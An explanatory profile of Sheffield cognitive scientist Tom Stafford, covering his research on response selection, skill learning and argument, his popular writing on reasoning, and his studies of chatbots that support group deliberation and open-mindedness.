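# Tom Stafford, cognitive scientist at the University of Sheffield: career, research and writing on reasoning and AI

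## What did Tom Stafford study, and what has he done at Sheffield?

Tom Stafford is Professor of Cognitive Science in the School of Psychology at the University of Sheffield, England. Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, drawing on psychology, neuroscience, computing and related fields. On his professional home page, he lists his subjects as learning, decision making, reasoning and bias. Readers interested in artificial intelligence are likely to come across him because he writes about AI and persuasion in his newsletter, *Reasonable People*, and works with computer scientists at Cambridge to study argument. Much of that work concerns large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on vast amounts of text to produce language.

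In his earlier research, which had little to do with persuasion, he spent years timing people's responses and building small computer models of how they chose them. He later studied data recorded by games and keyboards.

### Training and posts

Stafford completed his PhD at Sheffield in 2003. His thesis, listed in *Papers* on his website, is titled *Integrating psychological and neuroscientific constraints in models of Stroop processing and action selection*. In 2004 he and the engineer Matt Webb published *Mind Hacks*, a popular book about the brain. Its author note mentions academic research, freelance writing and a spell as a documentary researcher at the BBC. According to the note, he sometimes tells people he is a "computational cognitive neuroscientist", which is a fair description of his thesis work.

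He stayed at Sheffield. An author note from the e-book seller Everand, *Tom Stafford*, lists him as a research associate in the psychology department and an associate editor of *The Psychologist* magazine. A profile from the UK Reproducibility Network, which works to make research more reliable, is also titled *Tom Stafford* and describes him as a lecturer and "Research Improvement Lead". Neither is dated, so the order of his posts is clearer than the years he was promoted. The University of Sheffield's *Professor Tom Stafford* lists him as professor and director of taught postgraduate programmes. He set up one of those programmes, a master's degree that combines psychological research methods with data science.

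From 2020 to 2025 he was also the university's Research Practice Lead. In *Research*, Stafford describes the job as promoting "transparent, robust and reproducible research" across the institution. In September 2022 he became a Senior Research Fellow of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research systems work and how to improve them. There he leads a programme of experiments with research funders. In November 2023 the UK Reproducibility Network's institutional leads elected him their chair, according to *Done*, his dated log of activities.

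Stafford announced a career break in September 2025. In *London calling / Tools for Thought*, he told readers of his newsletter, *Reasonable People*, that he had started a nine-month secondment, one day a week, at the Wellcome Trust, the largest non-government funder of scientific research in the UK. The secondment continues his work with RoRI, and he expected to spend two days a week in London for most of 2026. On 2 February 2026 he also began a visiting professorship in Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, which runs to 18 January 2028. On 31 August 2026 he published a newsletter post titled "That was the year that was". The title would fit the end of a twelve-month break, but it is weak evidence that the break has ended.

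### How people pick a response

The Stroop task, the subject of the thesis, is one of the standard experiments in psychology. A person sees a word in coloured type and has to name the colour while ignoring the word. *Cognitive effort and active inference* describes the usual three conditions: the word matches the colour ("blue" in blue type), conflicts with it ("red" in blue type), or is replaced by a neutral string (a row of x's). Compared with the neutral string, a conflicting word makes people slower or less accurate (interference), and a matching word makes them faster or more accurate (facilitation). Interference is mostly one-way. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* notes that a conflicting word slows colour naming, but a conflicting colour does not slow reading.

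When Stafford began, the leading explanation was a small artificial neural network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland published in 1990 in *On the control of automatic processes*. It has one pathway for reading words and one for naming colours, and both lead to the same set of possible responses. Training gives the reading pathway stronger connections, because people have far more practice at reading than at naming colours. Another unit represents the instruction ("name the colour") and boosts the relevant pathway enough for it to compete.

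The part of the network described so far produces only levels of activity, say 0.6 for "blue" and 0.4 for "red". To turn those levels into one answer at one moment, Cohen and colleagues gave each response a running total. At every time step, the total for "blue" changes by an amount proportional to the activity for "blue" minus the activity for its strongest rival, plus random noise. The first total to reach a fixed threshold determines the answer, and the number of steps it took represents the reaction time. This is a version of the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 as a general account of quick choices.

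Stafford and his Sheffield colleague Kevin Gurney thought this last step accounted for a good part of the 1990 model's behaviour, while most readers of the 1990 paper treated it as an implementation detail. In *The role of response mechanisms* (2004), they examined the well-known finding that interference is larger than facilitation in people, meaning that a conflicting word slows responses more than a matching word speeds them up. They showed that the 1990 model depends on its response step for this asymmetry, contrary to earlier suggestions about where it came from.

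In the same paper, Stafford and Gurney compared several response mechanisms and found that all of them follow something like Piéron's law, an old regularity in reaction times. People respond faster to stronger stimuli, but with diminishing returns. The formula is RT = t₀ + k·I^(−β), where I is the intensity of the stimulus, t₀ is the fastest possible response, and k and β are constants. The shape of this curve is enough to make equal help and hindrance have unequal effects, without any special process for conflict. With invented values of 300 milliseconds for t₀, 200 for k and 1 for β, an input of 1 gives a reaction time of 500 milliseconds. Raising the input to 1.2 shortens that time by 33 milliseconds, while lowering it to 0.8 lengthens it by 50. Stafford and Gurney concluded that cognitive psychology had paid too little attention to how response mechanisms work.

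Three years later, Stafford and Gurney (2007) replaced the diffusion step altogether in *Biologically constrained action selection improves cognitive control*. They observed that the model of Cohen and colleagues gave the best available account of the Stroop task but still missed some key data, and they traced the failure to this step. If the word "red" appears a few hundred milliseconds before a patch of blue, a running total that retains all earlier evidence will already be partway towards "red" when the blue arrives. The longer the gap, the larger that lead becomes, but interference in people does not keep growing with the gap.

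The replacement came from neuroscience. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Gurney, all at Sheffield, had argued in 1999 that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select which of several competing actions proceeds. On this account, the output of the basal ganglia acts as a brake on every possible action. When the cortex signals strongly for one action, part of the basal ganglia releases the brake on that action while another part strengthens the brake on all of them. An action goes ahead when its brake has been released far enough, and the released signal then travels through the thalamus back to the cortex. The amount of release depends on how strong the competing signals are, so a weak distractor cannot be selected just because it has been present for a long time.

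Replacing the diffusion step with this mechanism brought the model closer to the core human data. It also left room for further control mechanisms, which improved the fit again. *Biologically constrained action selection improves cognitive control* rightly calls the basal ganglia the "putative" place where people make the final selection, because a closer match between a model's output and human performance does not measure what the basal ganglia do during the task. Each added mechanism also gives the modeller more freedom to fit existing results. The diagnosis is the stronger part of the case because it rests on changing one component of a working model and observing the effect.

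Stafford had already presented the idea in September 2000, well before finishing his thesis, in a poster on the basal ganglia and the Stroop task. A workshop paper followed in 2005. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025), an attempt to model the task, cites that paper for the view that the basal ganglia act as a selection mechanism in thinking as well as in movement.

Stafford criticised the diffusion model as an account of how people select a response, but he later used it as a measuring tool in studies of autism, alcohol use and smoking. Someone who answers slowly may be poor at the task or just cautious, and reaction times alone cannot separate the two. A diffusion model uses speed and accuracy together to estimate both ability and caution. In 2020, he and three colleagues published a study of how much statistical power researchers gain by using the model this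 way.

### Learning from game players

After using the Stroop task to study how people choose between responses they already have, Stafford studied how they learn new ones. This work began in a large European robotics project on "intrinsically motivated" learning, which means learning for its own sake, without an outside reward. The project ran from 2009 to 2013 with €5.9 million in funding, about €771,000 of it for Sheffield. He and his colleagues designed a task in which people had to discover by trial and error which movement produced a signal, and found that even very brief delays in the signal affected learning. The collaboration also brought him into early contact with machine learning. In 2014 he co-wrote an overview of motivation in animals, humans and robots with Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards.

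Few volunteers in laboratory studies of skill will practise anything for long, and watching thousands of them do it is impractical. For *Tracing the trajectory of skill learning*, Stafford and Dewar (2014) instead used the records of 854,064 people who played an online game in which they had to perceive, decide and click quickly. Each record held the score and time of each of a player's attempts, so Stafford and Dewar could follow the course of practice in people who were playing because they wanted to.

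Two results confirmed long-established laboratory findings. Scores rose with practice in a regular way, and players who spread out their practice did better afterwards than those who bunched it together. The more original result was that players whose first scores varied more went on to reach higher scores. Stafford and Dewar connected this with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. A learner can repeat whatever has worked best so far, or try something else that will probably go worse but may reveal a better method. On this reading, the erratic beginners were exploring, which helped them score higher later.

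The data cannot establish that interpretation, however, because nobody assigned the players to vary their play or take a day off. People who come back after a break may be keener than people who play ten games in one sitting and never return, and keenness alone could raise their scores. Players who improve quickly will also have a wide spread of early scores, so the variability could be a result of fast learning rather than a cause of it. Statistical controls help with some of this, but a sample of 850,000 only makes the association more precise and doesn't show that it is causal. The game records also contain little about who the players were, and one fast clicking game is a narrow basis for claims about learning other skills, such as playing the violin.

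Later work also supports the spacing result. Stafford and Haasnoot (2017) used records from more than 1.2 million players and again found that breaks helped. They estimated from time and location which breaks included a night's sleep, and found no extra benefit from those breaks, although laboratory experiments often report one. In 2022 a team including Stafford reported that spaced practice also helped in a different kind of game, a team battle game. Stafford says one ambition of his research is to have methods that "work with 400,000 data points as well as for 40".

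### Typing, bias and chess

Stafford has also studied typing, another skill that leaves a record. Parkinson's disease damages the basal ganglia's supply of dopamine, and according to one theory it disrupts habits in particular. If so, patients should make fewer of the mistakes that come from habit, such as typing a familiar sequence of letters where a similar one belongs. Stafford and colleagues tested this on Spanish and English typists with $100,000 from the Michael J. Fox Foundation, and reported in 2019 that patients made fewer such errors than healthy people. Sorting errors by type also helped the researchers tell the groups apart more accurately. That is promising for early diagnosis, though telling known patients from healthy volunteers is easier than detecting the disease in people who haven't been diagnosed.

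Stafford worked with the philosopher Jules Holroyd on implicit bias, the associations that can colour people's judgements of social groups without their intending it, under a Leverhulme Trust grant that ran from 2014 to 2016. In the experiments, which Scaife, Stafford and colleagues published in 2020, participants who were blamed for such biases expressed stronger intentions to change than participants who received no feedback. The results gave no support to the theory that blame makes people defensive, which is why trainers often tell people that they are not to blame. The study did not follow participants into their workplaces to see whether they acted on their intentions.

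The chess paper shows that a single analysis can be disputed even when it is very large. Earlier studies had suggested that women play below their strength against men because they feel pressure from a stereotype. In *Female chess players outperform expectations when playing men*, Stafford (2018) examined more than 5.5 million tournament games and found that women did slightly better against men than their ratings predicted. Smerdon and colleagues disagreed in a 2020 reply, *Female Chess Players Show Typical Stereotype-Threat Effects*. Both sides had enormous numbers of games, but they differed on how to adjust the comparison, particularly how far to trust ratings as a measure of what a player should score.

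### Research on research

Stafford had already encountered that problem as an analyst in a well-known experiment, which Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018. Twenty-nine teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. According to Stafford, an interactive display of the data by Mat Evans helped the group find an important confound. Stafford later co-wrote a study of how the choice of analysis had shaped those results, and another using many defensible analyses of data from a version of the Stroop task with alcohol-related words.

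Stafford has spent a growing part of his time on metaresearch, the study of how people fund, carry out, review and publish research. Much of this work now concerns funding. Funders usually send proposals to outside experts, who are busy, unpaid and increasingly hard to recruit. In distributed peer review, every applicant must instead judge some of the other applicants' proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. One worry is that applicants will mark down their competitors, so a funder may arrange the review so that nobody scores a direct rival. Another is that applicants know less about a neighbouring field than a chosen specialist would.

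Stafford has worked on a trial of the method with the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, and in 2025 he was external adviser and auditor for the first trial by UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder. RoRI's *People* lists Stephen Pinfield and Anna Butters as his colleagues on the project. A working paper appeared in September 2025, and in December Stafford and Butters argued in the higher-education outlet *Wonkhe* that the approach moves research "in a more democratic direction" and could be faster and fairer. Speed is easier to test than fairness. It is also harder to test whether the method picks better research, because there is no agreed measure of which proposals deserved funding and most rejected projects never happen.

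He has also worked on partial randomisation, in which a funder draws lots among proposals that have passed a quality check. In 2023 the university consulted him on its guidelines for generative AI. In June 2024 he hosted an "AI replication game" at Sheffield with the Institute for Replication. He also lists a preprint that compares human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at checking whether social science results reproduce.

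In January 2026 Stafford returned to modelling, where he had started, with "The 1,000 neuron challenge", a piece in the neuroscience publication *The Transmitter* about a competition to design small, efficient neural models. The hope is that such models will offer new insight into real brains and perhaps bring together modelling efforts that have so far been separate.

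## What has he written for the general public, and how did it turn to reasoning?

Stafford's first popular book came out a year after he finished his PhD. It covered the mind and brain in general, as did the blog and columns that followed. From 2014 he wrote more about whether arguments can change people's minds, which is now the main subject of his newsletter.

### *Mind Hacks*

O'Reilly, best known for its programming manuals, published *Mind Hacks* by Stafford and Webb in November 2004. The 396-page book contains 100 "hacks", a programmer's word for clever tricks. Each is a demonstration readers can try on themselves, followed by the science behind it. On his web page *For non-specialist audiences*, Stafford calls the book "the DIY book for cognitive science".

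One of the hacks demonstrates the blind spot. The reader draws a small cross on a sheet of paper, with a dot about eight centimetres to its right, then covers the left eye and looks steadily at the cross with the right. As the paper comes closer from arm's length, the dot disappears at about 30 centimetres, because its image then falls where the optic nerve leaves the eye, a patch of the retina with no light-sensitive cells. The reader sees plain paper there instead of a hole, and a line drawn through the dot even seems to run straight across the gap. So what people see is partly the brain's best guess, although the trick doesn't show whether the brain actively fills the gap or just fails to notice that anything is missing.

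This format works well for perception, because nearly everyone gets the same effect and readers can check it for themselves. It works less well for small average differences between groups, which no single reader could notice.

The book led to a blog, mindhacks.com, which covered psychology and neuroscience from roughly 2004 to 2020 and took no sponsorship for links or reviews. Stafford helped run it, but the clinical psychologist Vaughan Bell wrote most of it. On his website's *Writing* page, Stafford credits Bell with "99.9%" of the posts, which is too modest, since he posted there many times himself, often to republish his columns. His other popular work includes essays for *The Rough Guide Book of Brain Training* (2010), an ebook on morality and stories, *The Narrative Escape* (2010), and two free ebooks from 2011, *Explore Your Blind Spot* and *Control Your Dreams*.

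### The BBC and Conversation columns

From 2012 to 2017 Stafford wrote a regular column on the psychology of everyday life for BBC Future, a features website. He often built these columns of about 800 words around one experiment. In *The smart unconscious*, he described an experiment by Ran Hassin and colleagues. They showed a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one of a person's eyes and flashed bright squares at the other eye to keep the person from noticing the sum. People then read the correct answer, 2, aloud faster than a wrong answer such as 1, as if they had done the sum without being aware of it. Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found weaker evidence than Hassin's team had claimed.

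A column about gambling monkeys is closer to his later writing on reasoning. Gamblers often bet as though luck comes in streaks, even at roulette, where each spin is independent of the last. Tommy Blanchard and colleagues found the same bias in three monkeys, which tended to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded even when the rewards were random. Stafford pointed out that monkeys have no theory of probability, so their bias can't come from a mistaken one. The instinct probably helps them in the wild, where a monkey that finds one ripe fruit on a tree is likely to find more, and he concluded that people should be slower to call behaviour irrational. The experiment supports his point that the bias doesn't require a mistaken theory of probability, but it did not test whether the bias is useful in the wild.

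His column on why cyclists enrage motorists drew a large and often angry response. He argued that cyclists offend the "moral order" of the roads, because driving depends on everyone following shared conventions and drivers feel outrage at anyone who seems exempt. He linked this to evolutionary game theory and to experiments in which people pay to punish those who take advantage of a group, even when they gain nothing by it.

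Stafford had also described a cyclist who "seems to believe that the rules aren't made for them", and mentioned riding on pavements and running red lights. Readers took him to mean that cyclists typically break the law and that this is what angers drivers. "I screwed up," he wrote on his personal blog. By "rules" he had meant conventions, such as waiting in a queue of traffic, that cyclists break legally and sensibly. The corrected column describes cyclists "innocently following what they see are the rules of the road" while doing things that drivers aren't allowed to do. He added that he had ridden a bike nearly every day for over ten years.

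The correction removed a false implication but added no evidence. The punishment experiments were about money, and applying them to drivers' anger was Stafford's own conjecture. He also admitted leaving out other likely causes, joking that a suitable motto for the column would be "Telling the truth, just not the whole truth". These causes included people's selective memory for bad cyclists and the far greater danger of a collision for the cyclist.

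The BBC column started from everyday experience. His column in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, reviewed psychology and neuroscience stories in the news, usually critically. When measles outbreaks in the United States drew attention to parents who refuse vaccines, he disputed the common view that these parents only need to learn the facts. His own research on pollution had found that people's trust in a source depended mostly on whether they thought it had their interests at heart, and much less on how expert they thought it was. Stafford also cited Brendan Nyhan's finding that many opponents of vaccination would drop a false belief about vaccines but become more determined not to vaccinate. He wrote that such people may be wrong but shouldn't be called irrational.

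### *For argument's sake*

Stafford made the general case in an essay for Contributoria, a website where readers backed proposals for articles. In a Mind Hacks post, *What's the evidence for the power of reason to change minds?* (2014), he admitted that he had enjoyed the reading so much that he missed his deadline and had to find backers again. The essay came out in May 2014, and Lifehacker later republished it. In July 2015 he self-published *For argument's sake* (2015), an ebook of about 7,000 words that combines a revised version of the essay with a piece from The Conversation and an introduction.

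He was arguing against a popular picture of people as ruled by bias and hidden motives. He quotes Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, which calls people "pawns in a game", and cites Cordelia Fine's *A Mind of Its Own* and David McRaney's *You Are Not So Smart*. Such books draw on psychologists' findings, such as one that people holding a heavy clipboard judge public issues to be more important. Stafford thought it mattered a lot whether the picture was true, because democracy assumes that citizens can persuade one another with reasons. He wrote that if he believed these books, he would have to choose between his profession and his politics.

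He starts with one of the best experiments for the opposing view. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same short reports of research, with mixed findings on whether it deters murder. In one report, murder rates had fallen in 11 of 14 states after they adopted the penalty. People found flaws in the studies that went against their views and accepted the others, and both groups ended up more extreme than they had started.

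Stafford sees this as evidence of "the power of reason, not unreason". The participants were educated adults who had spent years forming their opinions, and he thinks rational people should not abandon such opinions over a few brief reports. That explains why they didn't change sides, but not why they became more extreme. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the death penalty deters murder, then reads a study that finds it does. If good studies are right 80 per cent of the time, and the reader is sure that this is a good one, the estimate should rise to 50 per cent. A sceptical reader might give the study only a one-in-four chance of being good and otherwise treat its result as a coin toss. The estimate should then rise to about 25 per cent. In this simple case, doubt about the study makes the rise smaller but never turns it into a fall.

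Stafford could make two replies. First, Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that rational people with different background assumptions can sometimes move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Second, Lord and colleagues asked participants how far their views had shifted, which is a weaker measure than comparing their views before and after. The participants' biased ratings of the studies are harder to excuse, because people judged a method more harshly when they disliked its result.

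Stafford returned to that bias in a BBC column, "How to overcome bias", which he republished on Mind Hacks. In a follow-up experiment, Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as objective as a judge or juror, but this made no difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The bias disappeared in that group. Stafford concluded that people want the truth, at least in this setting, but lack a method for finding it. The result fits his view well, though it doesn't rule out motivated thinking. Telling people to be fair may not change what they want to believe, and few people in a real argument have an experimenter to prompt them.

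Stafford uses an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo to show that good arguments can work. They tried to persuade students at the University of Missouri that passing an extra exam should be required for graduation, an idea the students hated. Half the students read strong arguments and half read weak ones. Half of each group heard that the plan was for Missouri, and the rest that it was for a university about 1,000 miles away. Neither kind of argument changed the views of students who thought the exam was for the distant university. Among those who might have to take it themselves, strong arguments reduced hostility to the plan and weak ones increased it.

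Stafford concludes that strong arguments persuade people who have a reason to think about them. He also cites a study by Joseph Paxton and colleagues in which strong moral arguments persuaded people only if they had time to think. The weak point is the word "strong", because experimenters in this line of research usually choose their strong arguments by testing which ones other students find convincing. The results therefore show that people who care can tell convincing arguments from unconvincing ones, but not that the convincing ones are sound.

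Logic puzzles avoid this problem because they have a right answer. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, G, 7 and 6. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose E and 6. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Fewer than 10 per cent of people get this right alone, but at least 75 per cent of small groups do.

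This is the best evidence in the essay. The groups' success rate is too high to be explained only by some groups having a member who already knew the answer. If 10 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Some groups must have reached an answer that none of their members would have found alone, and transcripts show them building the argument for it as they talk. Stafford is careful not to generalise too far. The members shared a goal and presumably trusted each other, and someone could prove that the answer was right. Arguments about the death penalty rarely have any of these advantages.

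The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for persuading other people, not for finding the truth on one's own. If so, people should be good at inventing reasons why they are right and bad at checking them, and groups should do better because their members check each other. This would explain the difference between individuals and groups. The theory fits the Wason results, but many of those results were already known when they proposed it, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

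Stafford's advice for changing someone's mind is to help them discover the gaps in their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like locks and speedometers, then asked them to explain how each one works. Their ratings dropped after they tried. Philip Fernbach and colleagues did the same with disputed American policies, such as single-payer health care. People who gave reasons for their position did not change it, while those who had to explain how the policy would work became more moderate. When Crawford and Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, people again lowered their ratings of how well they understood the policies, but their positions became no more moderate.

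Other later work has helped Stafford's case. Nyhan and Jason Reifler had warned in 2010 of a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false political belief strengthens it. Tom Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any. Some of the evidence for human irrationality has also weakened. On Mind Hacks, Stafford reported a review of 31 studies that Daniel Kahneman had used in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to show that subtle cues change behaviour. All 31 had found significant effects, but given their typical statistical power, only about 57 per cent, or roughly 18, should have done so. Kahneman replied that he had placed "too much faith in underpowered studies".

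The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) poses a harder challenge. She argues that people first have to notice an argument and then decide whether its source deserves their time, so the source may matter more than the quality of the argument. She thinks arguments can change minds, but only in favourable social conditions. Stafford had conceded much of this at the end of his essay, where he warns that anyone who relies on argument alone will have "a hard time" unless the listeners already like or trust them. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference matters in politics, where trust is often missing. *This article won't change your mind. Here's why*, an opinion piece in *The Guardian*, cites a study of 56 television debates in 22 elections, which found no evidence that they helped voters make up or change their minds. Viewers of a televised debate cannot answer back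 or ask for a better reason, so the study provides little evidence about conversation. It does suggest that the conditions Stafford describes are uncommon where politicians do most of their arguing.

### *Reasonable People*

Stafford took up the same theme in his Substack newsletter, *Reasonable People*. It had begun by May 2022, when *How to create better online environments* (2022), an episode of the *You Are Not So Smart* podcast, linked to it. Stafford had used an earlier book by the podcast's host, David McRaney, as an example of the irrationality genre, and McRaney was now about to publish one called *How Minds Change*.

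The newsletter's premise is that people are more reasonable than psychologists and journalists usually make them out to be. Stafford looks for the reasons behind beliefs that seem foolish, and checks whether new studies of persuasion support the gloomier view. In *Language models are persuasive*, he extends the argument to AI. In a June 2026 post, "Why we like to believe other people are stupid", he returns to the question he raised in the introduction to his ebook.

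Stafford has never promised a regular schedule, and in 2024 he went four months without posting. In the summer of 2026 he was posting most weeks. On 31 August he announced that he had paused subscription payments, but he kept writing, publishing posts on collective judgement on 7 September and promises on 21 September. As of 23 October, the post on promises was his latest.

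## How did his research on argument lead to work on AI?

In *For argument's sake*, Stafford relied on other people's experiments. Most of these measured whether groups gave better answers than individuals, and they showed much less about which parts of a discussion help. To study that, he needed hundreds of recorded conversations and a way to sort what people said in them, which is a task for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. His *Talks* page lists a lecture to Sheffield's natural language processing group in September 2019.

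By 2021 he was working with two computer scientists, Andreas Vlachos at Cambridge and Paul Piwek at the Open University. Piwek led their £711,020 grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Sheffield received £218,662 of it. The collaborators wanted to study arguments and build chatbots that could take part in them.

### Five hundred chats about four cards

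In *DeliData* (2023), Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos published 500 group chats about the Wason card puzzle. They had released a first version in 2021. Georgi Karadzhov was then a doctoral student at Cambridge.

The rule to test was again that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. In one chat the cards showed 6, S, A and 7, so the correct answer was to turn over A and 7.

Each person answered alone, discussed the puzzle in a chat for about five to seven minutes, then answered again. Volunteers from a university psychology department took part in 18 of the chats. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, took part in the other 482 and earned a bonus for a correct answer. Of the 1,579 participants, 11 per cent were right before the discussion and 33 per cent afterwards.

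Karadzhov and colleagues also gave partial credit, a quarter of a point for each card that a person rightly turned or left alone. On that scale, 64 per cent of the groups did better after talking than their members had done alone. In 43.8 per cent of the groups where at least one person finished with the correct answer, nobody had started with it, so the members can't simply have copied someone who already knew.

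The chat about 6, S, A and 7 shows how this can happen. One member had chosen 6 and S, another only A, and the third 6, A and 7. The third explained that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The second pointed out that the rule is about what is behind vowels, not what is behind even numbers, so the 6 was irrelevant. These two members each had part of the solution, and within a few messages all three agreed on A and 7.

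Arguments can also lead a group away from the answer. In another chat, one member reasoned clearly and patiently that only the A was worth turning, and the other two agreed. This was less common. A group talked someone out of a correct answer in only 4 per cent of the chats.

The study did not include people who spent the same five minutes thinking alone before their second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time. Karadzhov and colleagues also discarded 160 chats that were too short, too poor or too quiet, so the results describe only groups that really talked. Even so, the 33 per cent is far below the 75 per cent or more that small groups achieved in the studies Stafford had cited in his essay. Among the psychology volunteers it was 57 per cent, so the benefit of discussion probably depends a lot on who is talking and how hard they try.

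The chats are good evidence that people can combine incomplete reasoning into a correct answer. The caution in Stafford's essay still applies, though. One logic puzzle offers little guidance on a subject like Brexit, where people disagree about values and some have voted or built a social life around their position.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

The researchers labelled all 14,003 messages by what they contributed to the discussion. They were especially interested in "probing" messages, which add no information but prompt others to speak or explain themselves, such as asking why someone chose the 8. In groups that found the answer although no one knew it at the start, 17.3 per cent of messages were probing, compared with 14.4 per cent in groups where someone knew it from the start. The difference is small and doesn't show that the questions caused the success, but it suggested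 a modest role for a chatbot, which could ask such questions without knowing the answer.

Language models were not yet very good at this. Karadzhov and colleagues compared the original questions people had asked with ones retrieved from similar chats and ones written by DialoGPT, an early conversational model. Twenty-eight people ranked the candidates from 1 (best) to 4. The original questions averaged 2.12, the retrieved ones 2.15 and DialoGPT's 3.02. In one chat about whether to turn all the cards, DialoGPT instead wrote about evaluating a list of candidates in the coming days.

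*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which groups used a version of this chatbot while trying to spot AI-written text. Stafford is fourth of the six authors. The researchers hired 49 freelancers and showed them 14 three-paragraph news articles, each with one paragraph written by a language model. The freelancers first tried to identify the artificial paragraphs on their own, then discussed the same articles in 20 groups of two or three. Ten of the groups had the chatbot, which retrieved suitable questions from earlier discussions and reworded them to fit the conversation.

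| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without the chatbot | 45.83% | 54.76% | 8.93 points |
| Groups with the chatbot | 48.86% | 57.43% | 8.57 points |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Discussion helped, but the chatbot didn't make people more accurate. The groups that had it finished 2.67 points ahead, which is well within chance, and their members had been 3 points ahead before they used it. Lee and colleagues found that people in those groups took part more evenly and gave more varied reasons, which may be useful in a meeting. The artificial paragraphs came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, so the accuracy figures don't show how well people can recognise text from current models.

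### From changing minds to opening them

The grant with Piwek had a different aim, which was to help people understand views they reject. The Open University's web page for the project, *Opening Up Minds*, describes a plan for a panel of chatbots modelled on *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme in which panellists question witnesses about a controversy. Some bots would argue for a position, others would argue against it, and another would host. A member of the public could join in.

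One of the project's early experiments was still about changing minds. Altay and colleagues had reported that a few minutes with a chatbot made French adults more favourable to Covid-19 vaccines. People could pick questions for the chatbot to answer, while the comparison group read only 90 words of official information, so the chatbot might have worked because people could choose, or just because they read more. In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2022), the Sheffield psychologist Charlotte Brand and Stafford tested these explanations with 716 British adults who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral.

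Everyone read four short question-and-answer dialogues from a set of 20. Half the participants chose which ones to read, and the rest saw a random selection. Nobody could type a question, so the study tested only one feature of a chatbot. Choice made no difference, although Brand and Stafford had expected it to help, partly because of the research on intrinsic motivation that Stafford had worked on years before. Across both groups, the share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53 to 44 per cent.

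Random assignment makes the result about choice fairly secure. The overall fall is harder to interpret, because every participant read the dialogues and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most of the changes were also small. Of the 93 people who became more willing, 62 moved from "no" to "undecided" and only six from "no" to "yes". Brand and Stafford measured intentions and did not check who was later vaccinated.

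The project's main experiment did not aim to persuade participants. For *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022) collected 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccination. Stafford is fifth of the paper's seven authors. Participants thought they were talking to a chatbot, but five postgraduate students typed the replies, a method known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. The students could search a store of several thousand arguments, most of them from the debating website Kialo. They used it for about two-thirds of their replies and usually reworded what they found.

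Before and after the conversation, participants rated people on the other side. A vegan, for example, rated how far non-vegans have good reasons for their position and whether they are ignorant, irrational or immoral. A participant could finish as firmly vegan as before and still count as more open-minded.

The researchers then replaced the students with three chatbots. The first drew on Wikipedia. They trained the second on the students' conversations and gave it the store of arguments. The third, for comparison, chatted about holidays and weekends. The table shows the average change in the "good reasons" rating, on a seven-point scale.

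| Conversation with | Conversations analysed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Students posing as a chatbot | 120 | +0.35 |
| Argument chatbot | 150 | +0.22 |
| Wikipedia chatbot | 150 | +0.23 |
| Holiday chatbot | 50 | +0.08 |

Only the students did reliably better than the holiday chatbot. Just over half the participants who talked to the students still didn't change their rating, and their views of opponents' morals and intelligence hardly moved. The comparison also leaves out a third of the students' 183 conversations, because those participants didn't answer the questions afterwards.

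People found the argument chatbot clearer, more engaging and more persuasive than the Wikipedia one, but it did no more to open their minds. One conversation suggests that the ratings should be interpreted cautiously. The Wikipedia chatbot told a participant that it didn't know about Covid-19 and went on to typhoid and shingles, yet the participant came away with a higher opinion of the other side's reasons, which is hard to credit to the arguments. Farag and colleagues measured the effect only immediately afterwards, so it may not have lasted.

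### Can people state their opponents' reasons?

The Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, requires people to demonstrate open-mindedness rather than just claim it in a questionnaire. They try to pass as believers in something they reject, much as a machine tries to pass as human in Alan Turing's original test.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into an experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people, 100 from each side of the same three topics, to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54 per cent of imitations passed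 on vaccines, 65 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

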